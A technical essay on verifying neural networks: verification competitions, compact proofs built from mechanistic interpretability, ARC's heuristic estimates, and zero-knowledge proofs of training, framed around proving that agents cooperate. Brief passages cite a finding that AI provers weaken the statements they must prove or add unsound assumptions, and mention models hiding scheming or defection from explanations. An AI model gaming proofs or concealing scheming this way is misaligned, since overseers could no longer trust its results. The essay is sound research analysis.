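Ladner and colleagues also report results on complete test sets of 10,000 images for networks trained to be easy to verify. The best of these classifies 83.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. At a radius of 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved it correct and robust on 66% of the images and reached no answer within 1,000 seconds on another 6.6%. At a radius of 8/255, a network of the same type trained for that radius is provably correct and robust on only 35.5%.

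### Why the largest network is not the hardest

α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGG16, which has 10,000 times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network, but failed on over a third of the problems for the tiny vision transformers. One reason is that difficulty depends heavily on how much of the input may change.

Suppose only one pixel of a photograph may change. The first layer of VGG16 applies 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels, so one pixel affects at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million units. The other units keep their original values, and the verifier can treat them as constants. The effect spreads in later layers, but if the change is small, most units there stay active or stay inactive for every allowed change, so the verifier doesn't need to consider both cases. If only one colour value of the pixel varies, the network's outputs are piecewise linear in that value, and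 a verifier can in principle check the linear pieces one by one.

If all 150,528 input values may change at once, every unit can vary. The ranges then grow from layer to layer, and unless the changes are tiny, the final bounds are too loose to prove anything. The VGG16 problems include both extremes, and the competition reports don't give the size of the changes, so the guarantees behind "18 of 18" could be fairly weak.

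Other large networks in the competition have few inputs. One benchmark includes image generators with up to 68 million weights, but each generator takes only five numbers as input, and each problem restricts these to small ranges. Another has networks with up to 67 million weights and two inputs, and its problems cover all pairs of input values between −2 and 2. These networks are randomly generated rather than trained, many of their weights are zero, and their special structure is known to allow fast verification.

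For a language model, the equivalent of changing one pixel is changing one token of the prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this case doesn't need a verifier, because 32,000 runs of the model cover every possibility. Changing two tokens requires about a billion runs, and testing every combination soon becomes impractical as more tokens are allowed to change.

### Transformers and text

A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models. Its characteristic operation, attention, combines information from different parts of the input, using weights that the network calculates from the input. Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input and applies a function called softmax, which uses exponentials and division. A verifier can split a ReLU into two cases and treat it as exactly linear in each, but products and exponentials remain curved after every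 split, so splitting them only improves the verifier's approximation.

The competition's vision transformers are very small for this reason. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, while Llama-2-70B has 80 layers with 64 each. The proposers also replaced the usual normalization step, which divides by a number calculated from the input, with one that is linear after training. The resulting networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

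In the language benchmark, safeNLP, a large language model prepares the data, but the proof concerns only a small classifier with one hidden layer of 128 units. One set of problems is about recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other is about medical questions. The proposers prepared each problem in three steps:

1. They took a sentence and produced variants with typing errors, changed words or a different wording, the last with the language model Vicuna.
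2. They converted each variant into a list of 30 numbers, using the language model Sentence-BERT.
3. They took the smallest box that contains all of these lists.

The verifier has to show that the classifier recognises every point in the box. α,β-CROWN proved this in 433 cases and found a counterexample in the other 647. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, which may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers a new wording only if the wording's numbers fall inside the box. The proof does not include Sentence-BERT, so somebody would have to run that model on each new sentence to check.

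None of the benchmarks in the two competition reports contains a network that writes text, but research on verifying such networks has started. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT* (2026), in which Duong, Le and Nguyen work towards a method of enclosing the possible internal values of large GPT models.

### Networks that steer a system over time

Every problem in VNN-COMP concerns a network's output for one input. A separate competition covers networks that act repeatedly. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its 2026 edition, which applied four tools to 12 benchmarks. In each benchmark, a network receives the state of a physical system and outputs a control signal, the system changes according to known equations, and the network receives the new state.

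In the cruise-control benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 units sets a car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The car ahead suddenly brakes. The tools have to prove that over the next five seconds, or 50 consecutive decisions, the distance between the cars never falls below 10 plus 1.4 times the rear car's speed, for every starting position and speed within narrow ranges. Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, includes a model of how the aircraft move, which the ACAS Xu properties lacked. Nine networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the tools have to determine whether two aircraft can come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

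The main difficulty is that errors accumulate. In a simple example, the state is a single number x, the controller returns u = x/2, and the next state is x − u, so the state halves at every step. A verifier that tracks only ranges starts with x between −1 and 1 and computes that u is between −0.5 and 0.5. Subtracting the second range from the first puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. The computed range grows by half at every step although the true one shrinks, and after 50 steps it extends past 600 million in both directions. The competing tools therefore track how the control signal depends on the state, for instance with polynomials and a bound on the remaining error, which slows the growth but doesn't always stop it.

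The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP avoids the problem with an induction. It adds a second network, called a safety certificate, that marks some states as acceptable. The verifier proves two facts about every state within the limits:

- If the certificate accepts a state, that state is safe.
- If the certificate accepts a state, it also accepts the next one.

A system that starts in an accepted state therefore stays safe forever, although the verifier only had to consider a single step. A proof that an agent cooperates for three months would probably need something similar, because hourly decisions over that time add up to about 2,160 steps. But it would also need a formal description of which states are acceptable and of everything that can happen between two decisions, which a few equations provide in the case of a car.

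The cruise-control benchmark represents the other driver's behaviour as a single fixed number, the rate of braking. If the other driver were also a network, its decisions would become part of the equations, and a proof would have to bound the possible outputs of both networks at every step.

### How far this is from a proof about a language model

The model with 70 billion weights from the earlier example is about 500 times as large as VGG16 and 900,000 times as large as the bigger vision transformer. Its weights alone would take 70 GB, nearly three times the memory of the best graphics processor the competition offers. More hardware would help, and the competition allows only a few hours per benchmark. But Sasaki and colleagues see other obstacles to applying current methods to the very large networks used in many real applications.

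The range of inputs is a bigger obstacle. Each vision transformer proof covers 10^1,466 nearly identical images out of 10^7,398 possible ones. The fairness condition applies to every counterpart whose code and proof fit into the prompt, and there are about 10^18,453 possible prompts. Some proofs, such as those in cersyve, cover a trained network's whole input range, but the cersyve networks have at most 4,000 weights and six inputs.

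About 1,075 of the 3,373 regular problems in 2026 test whether a network gives the same answer for slightly altered versions of one image. The 1,080 safeNLP problems test much the same property for sentences, and together the two groups make up 64% of the total. Most of the others require outputs to stay within given limits, or to rise when an input rises. As with ACAS Xu, the inputs usually form a box. No benchmark described in either report restricts its inputs to those a proof checker accepts, as the fairness condition requires.

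These difficulties also occur together. The proofs about the competition's largest trained network are each about a single photograph, and the broadest proofs are about some of its smallest networks. Its transformers are small, and the proofs about them cover only tiny changes.

### A slightly edited program

Could local robustness at least show that a network which cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with very similar programs? Suppose the network's input is a list of a program's character codes, each divided by 127 to lie between 0 and 1. The ASCII codes for C and D are 67 and 68, so the two letters are 1/127 apart, or about 0.008.

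With the radius of 1/255 from the image example, the box around FairBot's code contains no other program, because all its other points have fractional character codes, which don't correspond to any text. For real programs, the proof is then no more useful than an execution trace for FairBot alone.

With a radius of 1/127, the box does contain other programs, including a version of FairBot that defects against everyone because the C in its "return C" line has been changed to a D. If the network cooperates with FairBot, a proof that it is locally robust with this radius also proves that it cooperates with this defector and is therefore exploitable.

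Adding a comment at the top of FairBot's code doesn't change what the program does, but it shifts all the later characters, so the new version falls far outside the box. Language models represent each token as a long list of numbers instead of a single code, but distances between those lists don't reliably match differences in what programs do either.

Local robustness makes sense for photographs because slightly changing their colours doesn't change what they show. But changing a single character in a program can reverse what it does, so a useful specification for the Prisoner's Dilemma has to refer to the counterpart's behaviour.

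## A small transformer that finds the largest number: proofs about behaviour on all inputs

The fairness condition covers every possible counterpart, so its proof has to cover nearly all of a network's inputs. In the competitions, only networks with a few input numbers have proofs that broad. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtained such proofs for small transformers, some with 10^36 possible inputs. They used mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it carries out.

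### The task and the network

The network receives K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. In the main experiments K is 4. For example, the correct output for (20, 50, 7, 31) is 50. Unlike recognising a seven, this task has an exact mathematical definition.

The network is a transformer with a single layer, a single attention head and no ReLU units. It has about 8,300 weights and works in three steps:

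1. It looks up a list of 32 values for each number and adds another list for the number's position.
2. The attention head gives each number a score, which depends on that number and on the last number in the sequence. Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.
3. Each number adds to the totals of the 64 possible answers in proportion to its share, and the last number also adds to them directly. The network outputs the answer with the highest total.

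Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. They also devised 102 proof strategies. Each strategy is a program that takes the weights of any such network and calculates a percentage, together with a general argument that this percentage never exceeds the network's true accuracy. A complete proof about one network consists of the general argument and an execution trace of the program. The argument is short, so the number of operations in the trace practically determines the length of the proof. (The researchers counted these operations but did not write out the traces, and they left rounding errors to later work.)

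### Running every input

The simplest strategy is to run the network on all 64^4 (16.8 million) inputs and count the right answers, which gives the exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues estimate that this takes 2^47 operations, which seems high, since a network this small needs only about 65,000 operations per input, or 2^40 in total.

Either way, the method soon becomes impossible, because each additional number in the sequence multiplies the number of inputs by 64. For K = 20 they estimate 2^148 operations, about 2^70 times as many as it took to train the language model GPT-3.

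### How knowing the mechanism shortens the proof

The weights implement a simple algorithm. A number's attention score rises steadily with its size, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The largest number therefore gets most of the attention, and the head copies the number it attends to into the output. The numbers' positions and the direct contribution of the last number have little effect.

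The cubic strategy uses the fact that the network's output comes from a weighted average. Suppose we want to show that the network prefers 50 to the wrong answer 49 for (20, 50, 7, 31). Ignoring positions, it does so exactly when a sum of four terms, one for each number, is negative. Each term is the exponential of the number's score, multiplied by how strongly that number and the direct contribution together favour 49 over 50. Call the terms for 20 and 7 T₂₀ and T₇, and let R be the sum of the other two. Then

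R + T₂₀ + T₇ ≤ the larger of R + 2T₂₀ and R + 2T₇.

The sums on the right belong to the inputs (20, 50, 20, 31) and (7, 50, 7, 31). If the network avoids the wrong answer on both, it also avoids it on the original input. So the program only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), and it assumes the worst possible order for each. This takes 2^25 operations and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%.

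The subcubic strategies avoid checking every combination of three numbers. For example, a program can find the most harmful direct contribution any last number could make and use it for every input. This reduces computation but combines worst cases that may never occur together, and the proved accuracy falls to 34.9%.

As with interval bounds, the loss comes from treating parts of the calculation that depend on the same quantity as if they were independent. Rearranging the calculation recovers much of this loss. If one part contributes y and another contributes −y, the program can move the y from one part to the other before it looks for the worst cases, so that the two cancel. The researchers knew where to do this because the mechanism showed them which quantities vary most. The rearrangement raised the proved accuracy to 70.2%.

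Even shorter proofs simplify the table of attention scores, which has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. The scores hardly depend on the last number, so the rows are nearly identical. One pattern in the table is about 620 times as strong as the next, so the program can replace the table with this pattern and a bound on the error.

| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy (average of 151 networks) |
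|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic: at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Subcubic, with the rearrangement | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, without it | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Simplified score table | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Simplified score table, cheapest error bound | 2^21 | 31.6% |

The last two strategies save little or no computation here because the network is so small. As the network gets larger, though, the computation they need to handle the score table grows more slowly.

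The strategies also work for longer sequences. Gross and colleagues applied them to another 604 networks, with K up to 20. For K = 20, the cubic strategy proved an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes, although nobody could ever run a network on all 10^36 inputs.

A proof of 95.3% accuracy would not establish the fairness condition for FairBot, because that condition allows no exceptions. The cubic strategy leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs uncertified, and the average network is wrong on about 13,000 of these. FairBot could still check whether a particular input is certified, since the program calculates the accuracy figure by counting the inputs on which it can show that the network is right. But accuracy also treats all inputs as equally likely, whereas a defector would look for a program among the exceptions.

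### Why small errors add up

The score table is the product of four matrices. The researchers split each matrix into its leading patterns and a remainder that looks like noise. The product of the four remainders is the error that the simplified table leaves out.

In the most closely studied network, this error changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. Neighbouring numbers differ by about 7 on the same scale, so the error is harmless. But finding the 1.85 bound requires multiplying the matrices, the computationally heavy step that the shorter proof is meant to avoid. The alternative is to measure each remainder separately and assume they combine in the worst possible way.

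A matrix stretches vectors more in some directions than in others. The greatest stretch factors of the four remainders are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Unless we know more about the matrices, we have to allow for the possibility that each one's output points exactly where the next one stretches most. The factors then multiply to about 30, which allows a difference of up to 43 between two scores. Other methods give better or worse bounds:

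| Method | Bound on the error | Equivalent difference between input numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the four remainders and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Remove two leading patterns from each matrix, then bound differences within rows | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the greatest stretch factors | 43 | 6 |
| Bound differences within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices (Frobenius norms) | 2,732 | 390 |

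With a bound of 43, the proof can't rule out that the network attends more to 45 than to 50. The bound of 97 comes from the method that produced the 31.6% in the previous table.

All this happens within one part of a single layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such noise stays small as it passes through a network. If so, the problem gets worse with depth, and Llama-2-70B has 80 layers.

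### Other tasks and larger models

The networks above have no ReLU layer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) added one in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Their networks learn addition modulo 59, where 58 + 3 = 2. They found that each of the layer's 512 units calculates the area of one rectangle under a curve, and that together the units approximate an integral. They used this to prove, without running every input, that the approximation is off by at most 48% to 70%, depending on the part of the calculation. The actual error is 3% to 5%. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of why the errors of neighbouring rectangles partly cancel.

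Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their program for proving a minimum accuracy took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every input. It proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but no useful minimum for about half. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not work the way the researchers' explanation described.

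*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, from June 2026, moves on to a language model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the main obstacle to larger models as the need to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. Its remedy is a general recipe that turns a crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe the activity in all layers of the first with one shared list of features. The recipe bounds the error at each layer by

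(new error) + L × (error at the previous layer),

where L is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If L were 10, an error of 0.01 would grow to 100 after four layers. The resulting bounds are informative for individual ReLU layers but say nothing useful about the whole model.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies verifiers to GPT-2 and to larger language models such as Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights, but with a more modest goal. Researchers often interpret a language model by studying simpler networks that imitate its layers. The paper proves limits on how far these imitations can deviate from the real layers when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms. Each limit covers a single layer and, like local robustness, only inputs close to a given sentence. Chaining the layers together would require proofs that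 cover larger sets of inputs, about five times larger at one middle layer of GPT-2.

Other researchers are formalizing networks in proof assistants. *TorchLean* uses the same definition of a network to run it and to prove theorems about it, so the code and the theorems cannot end up describing different networks. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), the language model GPT-5.6 Sol derived theorems about what multi-head attention can express, and Lean checked them. These theorems are about an architecture, whereas a fairness proof must be about a particular set of weights.

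### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, concluded from it that proofs about large networks are unworkable in the long run. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to bound every interaction between a network's parts, including the many that happen to be irrelevant. It is also notoriously hard to prove that something has no pattern. For example, a tenth of the digits of π are zeros if they behave like random digits, but ARC says a proof of this is considered out of reach.

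ARC therefore wants to replace proofs with heuristic explanations, in which an estimate starts by treating the parts of a calculation as unrelated and is revised when someone points out a connection. In ARC's simple example, the task is to estimate the sum of 20 terms that each average 4.5. Once the first two turn out to be 5 and 4, the estimate is 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90, and it becomes exact when all 20 terms are known. For the networks that find the largest number, ARC's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did, because ARC approximated the errors instead of assuming the worst case.

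ARC also proposes a way to score explanations, called surprise accounting. Its example is a circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs that always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, this is 256 separate coincidences, or 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three times out of four on random inputs, reduces the total to about 107 bits. The best explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. It reduces the total to 23 bits, all of which are used to describe the pattern, because the explanation is also a proof that the circuit always outputs TRUE.

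FairBot can't act on an estimate. PA can prove from an execution trace that an estimator returns 99% for a particular network, but this doesn't imply that the network cooperates.

A less strict agent could cooperate whenever the estimate is high enough. Mutual cooperation earns 3 points and mutual defection earns 1, so if mutual defection is the only alternative, cooperating is worthwhile when the other side cooperates with a probability above 1/3. However, such an agent can be exploited. Suppose TRUE means "defect" in ARC's circuit. An agent that has noticed only the OR gate would expect a program that never cooperates to cooperate a quarter of the time. A defector can hide a pattern far more thoroughly than this, and the estimate stays wrong until someone finds the pattern.

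*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the related objection that an explanation of limited size would have to reserve room for hidden scheming, even though the scheming doesn't affect the model's ordinary performance. Someone working at ARC reported in a 2026 comment that ARC now has much clearer answers to most such questions.

ARC's recent work centres on the "matching sampling principle". *Low probability estimation* describes this as the conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. In 2026 ARC launched a public contest for such algorithms on networks with random weights. But only matching random sampling would not be enough to catch a network that defects against one particular program. Estimates seem more useful for deciding where to look for a proof, since there is no point in searching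 for a fairness proof if a network probably isn't fair.

### What AI provers change

AI systems now do much of the work of writing machine-checked proofs, as they did for the Lean formalization of agents with proof budgets. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) reports that language models have made it increasingly practical to formalize research-level mathematics. In an experiment in *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an AI agent produced for $70 a mathematical document ready for translation into the proof assistant Isabelle. The document took two hours of computing and a day of human review, while the human-written version had taken about five days.

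For proofs about networks, this removes part of the bottleneck that *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes. An AI prover could adapt a known kind of argument, such as the one behind the cubic strategy, to a new architecture. But most of the proof's length comes from the execution trace, which involves every weight. The length of the shortest proof depends only on the network, the statement and the proof system, so a better prover may find that proof sooner but can't shorten it.

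Provers don't supply the specification either. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) found that AI agents tend to weaken the statement they are supposed to prove, or add unsound assumptions, when doing so lets them complete the proof. It recommends that human experts take charge of the specification. In *AIProver* (2026), Lean checks some properties of a formalization, but a separate judge has to decide whether the proof follows the original argument without new assumptions. This limitation matters a great deal for agents that act over months, because nobody has formally defined cooperation for them, and less in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where the fairness condition is already precise.

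### Could AI find the understanding as well?

There is good reason to think that better explanations of a network could make proofs about it much shorter. Nobody knows the length of the shortest fairness proof for a large network, only the lengths of proofs that people have thought of. For K = 4, researchers reduced the estimated number of operations from 2^47 to 2^25 while still proving 95.3% accuracy. Wu and colleagues provide even clearer evidence. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network could not be used to prove anything about its accuracy, but they used theirs to prove at least 95% accuracy for nearly half of the networks. The networks were the same, so the improvement came entirely from a better explanation.

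The search for explanations also seems well suited to AI. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that compact proofs can assess any explanation of a network's mechanism, whatever method produced it. Each attempt gets a score from the length of its proof and the strength of its bound, without human judgement, and a proof checker rejects any that are wrong. Gross and colleagues developed their explanations by hand, but AI agents could try millions on a single network.

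There is little sign of this yet for large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews AI agents that investigate other models, and reports that current tools for looking inside a network give these agents no clear advantage. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science". These are limits of present methods and could change quickly.

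ARC's objection would remain even if they did. If part of a network really is noise, there is no pattern for a more intelligent investigator to find. But a proof only has to show that the noise is too small to change the answer. In the network that finds the largest number, neighbouring scores are about 7 apart, so an error bound of 5.67 is small enough, but a bound of 43 is too large. Whether short proofs exist for large models therefore depends on how large the gap between their top two scores is, compared with the most that the unexplained parts could change it.

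The owner of a network has some control over both. Ladner and Althoff trained an imitation of one GPT-2 layer to be easy to verify, and the limit they could prove on its error fell by about 90%. A player who wants others to recognise its network as a cooperator could try training the network itself this way.

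## Cryptographic proofs that a training run was carried out as declared

The proofs in the last three sections establish what a network with given weights computes. Another approach is to prove how the weights were produced. If two players agree that a certain training procedure produces cooperators, each may only need evidence that the other followed it.

### The statement

Training is a computation, so someone can prove that it ran correctly. Its inputs are the starting weights, the data, the algorithm with its settings, and a seed, a number from which the program derives all its random choices, such as the order of the examples. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, write the core of the statement as three equations:

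C_D = Com(D), C_M = Com(M), M = Train(D).

Com produces a commitment, the kind of fingerprint used in proofs of inference. The commitments C_D and C_M are public, while the data D and the model M can stay secret. For a neural network, Train also includes the starting weights and the seed.

Because many data sets share each fingerprint, a proof of training must show that the trainer has a suitable D, not just that one exists. This requirement is called knowledge soundness.

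The statement also assumes that Train always gives the same result for the same inputs. Floating-point rounding can make the results differ, and Melissaris and colleagues point out that there is then no unique sequence of steps to check. Systems of this kind therefore scale all numbers up and round them to integers.

### From one update to a single proof

Suppose a network has one weight, w = 1, and outputs w times its input x. The only training example is x = 2, with the correct answer 6. Training reduces the squared error (wx − 6)² by subtracting 1/16 of its slope (the gradient) from w.

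The trainer first commits to the data and the starting weights. For a large data set, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses a Merkle tree. The trainer hashes every example, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left. With 200,000 examples, a list of 18 hashes is enough to show that a particular example belongs to the set.

Next, the trainer rewrites the update as a circuit, a list of very simple equations:

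- p = w · x
- e = p − 6
- g = 2 · x · e
- 16 · (w − w′) = g

Here p = 2, e = −4 and g = −16, so the new weight w′ is 2. Any other value breaks at least one equation. The circuit for a real update covers the forward pass that computes the outputs, the backward pass that computes the gradients, and the change to the weights.

Most of these equations come from matrix products, which the sumcheck protocol handles efficiently. For functions such as the exponential, the prover uses a public table of all valid input-output pairs and shows that every pair in the computation appears there. A single table would often be far too large. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits each exponent into five 16-bit pieces. Because e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b, five tables of 65,536 entries each can then replace a single table of 2^80 entries.

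The two sides of each equation only have to leave the same remainder when divided by a large prime, so a trainer could cheat by using wrong values that still pass. Suppose the prime is 31 and the trainer has to divide 7 by 2. The correct answer is 3 with remainder 1, but 19 with remainder 0 also passes, because 2 · 19 = 38, and 38 leaves 7 when divided by 31. Melissaris and colleagues found that earlier systems had gaps like this. Their own system also requires a proof that the quotient is within a limit, here 15, which excludes 19.

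The proof of each update contains fingerprints of the weights before and after it, so the updates form a chain. Thousands of separate proofs would be cumbersome to store and check. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023, since updated), a survey, describes how Kaizen, a 2024 system, solves this problem. Each new proof also shows that the previous one was valid, so checking the last proof verifies the whole run, and that proof is no longer than the others. Akgül and colleagues instead merge proofs in pairs, which several machines can do at once. Merging 10,000 proofs takes 8.7 minutes on four graphics processors, although producing those proofs one after another would take about 47 hours.

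### Zero knowledge and computational soundness

A proof is zero-knowledge if the checker learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. Formally, a program without access to the secrets must be able to produce imitation proofs that no efficient program can distinguish from real ones. A real proof then reveals nothing that the checker couldn't have generated alone. Players who read each other's code already have the weights, but they may still want to keep their training data private.

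Like certificates of inference, these proofs are only computationally sound, so a cheater with unlimited computing power could forge one. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, put the chance of success for a cheater with realistic computing power at about 2^−127, assuming that a standard elliptic-curve problem is as hard as cryptographers believe.

Such bounds apply to the protocol, not to the software that implements it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, found that proofs from a public version of the inference prover zkLLM still passed after the model's weights were changed, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim. A FairBot relying on that code could have accepted a proof about a different network.

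### Results from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Garg and colleagues proved cryptographically that a logistic regression with about 1,000 weights had been trained as declared. Abbaszadeh and colleagues later did the same for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, using their system Kaizen. Proving each update took about 15 minutes. Liang and colleagues report both results.

The systems for language models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to avoid most of the work. LoRA freezes the existing weights and trains small additional matrices. For example, it might train two thin matrices with 65,536 weights in total alongside a frozen matrix with 16.8 million. The proof still has to cover the computation through the frozen weights, but the prover commits to those weights only once.

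| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11, 10 million weights | one update of all weights | 882 s, plus 218 s for commitments | 1.6 MB | 0.13 s |
| zkLoRA (August 2025) | six language models, 3 to 13 billion weights | one LoRA update on one text | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments | 136–233 MB (commitments) | 1.9–3.7 s |
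| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (October 2025) | language model of unstated size | one LoRA update | 17–31 s | 0.2 MB | 0.008 s |
| The same | the same | all updates, merged | 8.7 min for merging 10,000 | 4.1 MB | 0.18 s |
| zkLLMPoT (October 2026) | language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | the loss on one text of 512 tokens, no updates | 41–59 s, plus 138–206 s for commitments | 17–20 MiB | 0.4 s |

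Akgül and colleagues' results look the most practical, because anyone can check an entire fine-tuning run in a fifth of a second. But they don't name the base model, so we can't tell whether their proofs are faster because of a better method or a smaller model.

The proofs by Akgül and colleagues also leave the trainer some freedom. The circuit approximates certain functions, so it accepts each number in an update that lies within a tolerance of the exact value, by default at least 0.003. Read literally, this rule would allow a weight to drift by 30 over 10,000 updates, far more than the usual size of a weight. Enforcing the tolerance at every step does not stop these errors from adding up, though Akgül and colleagues argue that it prevents anyone from exploiting the tolerance. A fixed rule for every rounding, like the one in Solberg's inference system, would remove this freedom.

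Melissaris and colleagues prove the complete training of 100 decision trees in 19 to 53 minutes on a single processor thread. They check the finished trees instead of replaying the training. At every branch, the chosen question must be the one that improves the predictions most. Neural networks have no comparable test, because training usually stops before the weights reach an optimum. The final weights depend on every earlier update, so a prover has to go through all of them.

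### What zkLLMPoT proves

The name zkLLMPoT suggests a proof of training for large language models, but the system proves something else. An auditor and a trainer go through these steps:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the average error in predicting the next token, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The trainer commits to the finished weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and proves the resulting value v.

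The statement proved is v = L(f(S)), where f is the network with the committed weights, S is the set of texts and L is the measure. It does not include the training algorithm or the training data, so the proof would still pass if the trainer had trained on anything else or copied the weights from someone else. Liang and colleagues say that their protocol does not cover the updates, and warn against reading the certificate as "a broader guarantee about a model's safety, provenance, or fitness". By the definition in Melissaris and colleagues, the certificate is a proof of inference.

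This is also why it is fast. The proving time doesn't depend on the number of updates, so comparing it with Kaizen's 15 minutes per update means comparing two different tasks. Liang and colleagues calculated their proving times by adding up separate measurements for each type of operation, made on artificial numbers with the dimensions of real models. They did not time a complete proof for a trained model.

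The trainer still can't tune the model to the texts, because the trainer commits to the model before seeing them. If the auditor draws 3,000 programs at random and the committed model responds correctly to all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 programs of that kind. This is more relevant to cooperation than a proof of training, because it concerns what the model does. But it is still a test, so it proves nothing about how the model responds to FairBot unless the auditor happened to draw FairBot. A player who has the weights can run the same test without a certificate.

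### The distance to a frontier run

The best proofs of training on large models cover LoRA updates. Training a frontier model from scratch updates all of its billions of weights, and no published system proves full updates at that scale.

The cost of proving a training run can be estimated roughly from how much longer proving takes than training. Xia and colleagues cite a factor of about 1,000 for zkLoRA. In their own measurements on a model with 7 billion weights, the factor was 5,000 for texts of 64 tokens and 11,100 for texts of 2,048 tokens. The last figure implies that an ordinary update takes 0.023 seconds, but an A100 graphics processor would need nearly 0.2 seconds to update a whole model of this size, even at its peak speed. The measurement may cover only one layer of the model, or it may compare a proof for the whole model with the training of one layer. In the second case, the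 true factor would be closer to 1,000.

If proving a training run takes 1,000 to 11,000 times as long as the run itself, a 90-day run would take 250 to 2,700 years to prove on the same hardware. Many machines could work on different updates at once if the trainer saved the intermediate weights, so the obstacle is the amount of computation rather than the waiting time. Training Llama-2-70B in 2023 took roughly 200 years of A100 time. Proving that run would take 200,000 to 2 million years of A100 time, and current frontier runs are much larger.

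If all the weights are trained, the prover must also commit to all of them again after every update. Liang and colleagues measured about 130 seconds per billion weights, so this would take around two and a half hours per update for a model with 70 billion weights. Over the roughly 500,000 updates in such a run, it would add about 150 A100-years, which is nearly as much computing time as the training itself but very little compared with the proofs.

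The training would also have to use number formats that suit the proof. Akgül and colleagues' integer version made the model's predictions slightly worse, raising perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 2 to 3%. Xia and colleagues list as an open question whether such formats stay accurate in training. Better methods and special hardware will reduce the overhead of proving training, perhaps quickly, since the overhead of proving inference has already fallen a lot. But a 1,000-fold overhead is still far more than a company would routinely pay for.

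### Cheaper evidence

If two players are willing to share their data, it is much simpler for each to repeat the other's training with exact arithmetic and compare the weights. Repeating a run takes as much computation as the original, while proving it takes at least 1,000 times as much. Proofs are useful when the data must stay secret, or when many people need to check the result and can't all repeat the run.

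Several methods are cheaper still, but each requires more trust:

| Evidence | Extra cost | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of every update | 1,000 to 11,000 times the training | the cryptographic assumptions and the checking software |
| Saved checkpoints, with parts of the run repeated | storage and the repeated parts | that the trainer was honest in the other parts |
| Several companies run the same training and a referee settles disputes | one full run per company | that at least one of them is honest |
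| Trusted hardware that signs a statement about the code it ran | 3–6% in Akgül and colleagues' test, which protected only the sampling and monitoring code | the chip's manufacturer and design |
| Commitments to intermediate values, with samples repeated in trusted hardware | 11–36% in a fine-tuning system that Xia and colleagues describe | the hardware, and that the sample was large enough |

In the version with a referee, the companies compare their saved weights halfway through the run, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. After about 19 comparisons, they have found which of the 500,000 updates they first disagree on, and the referee only has to repeat that one.

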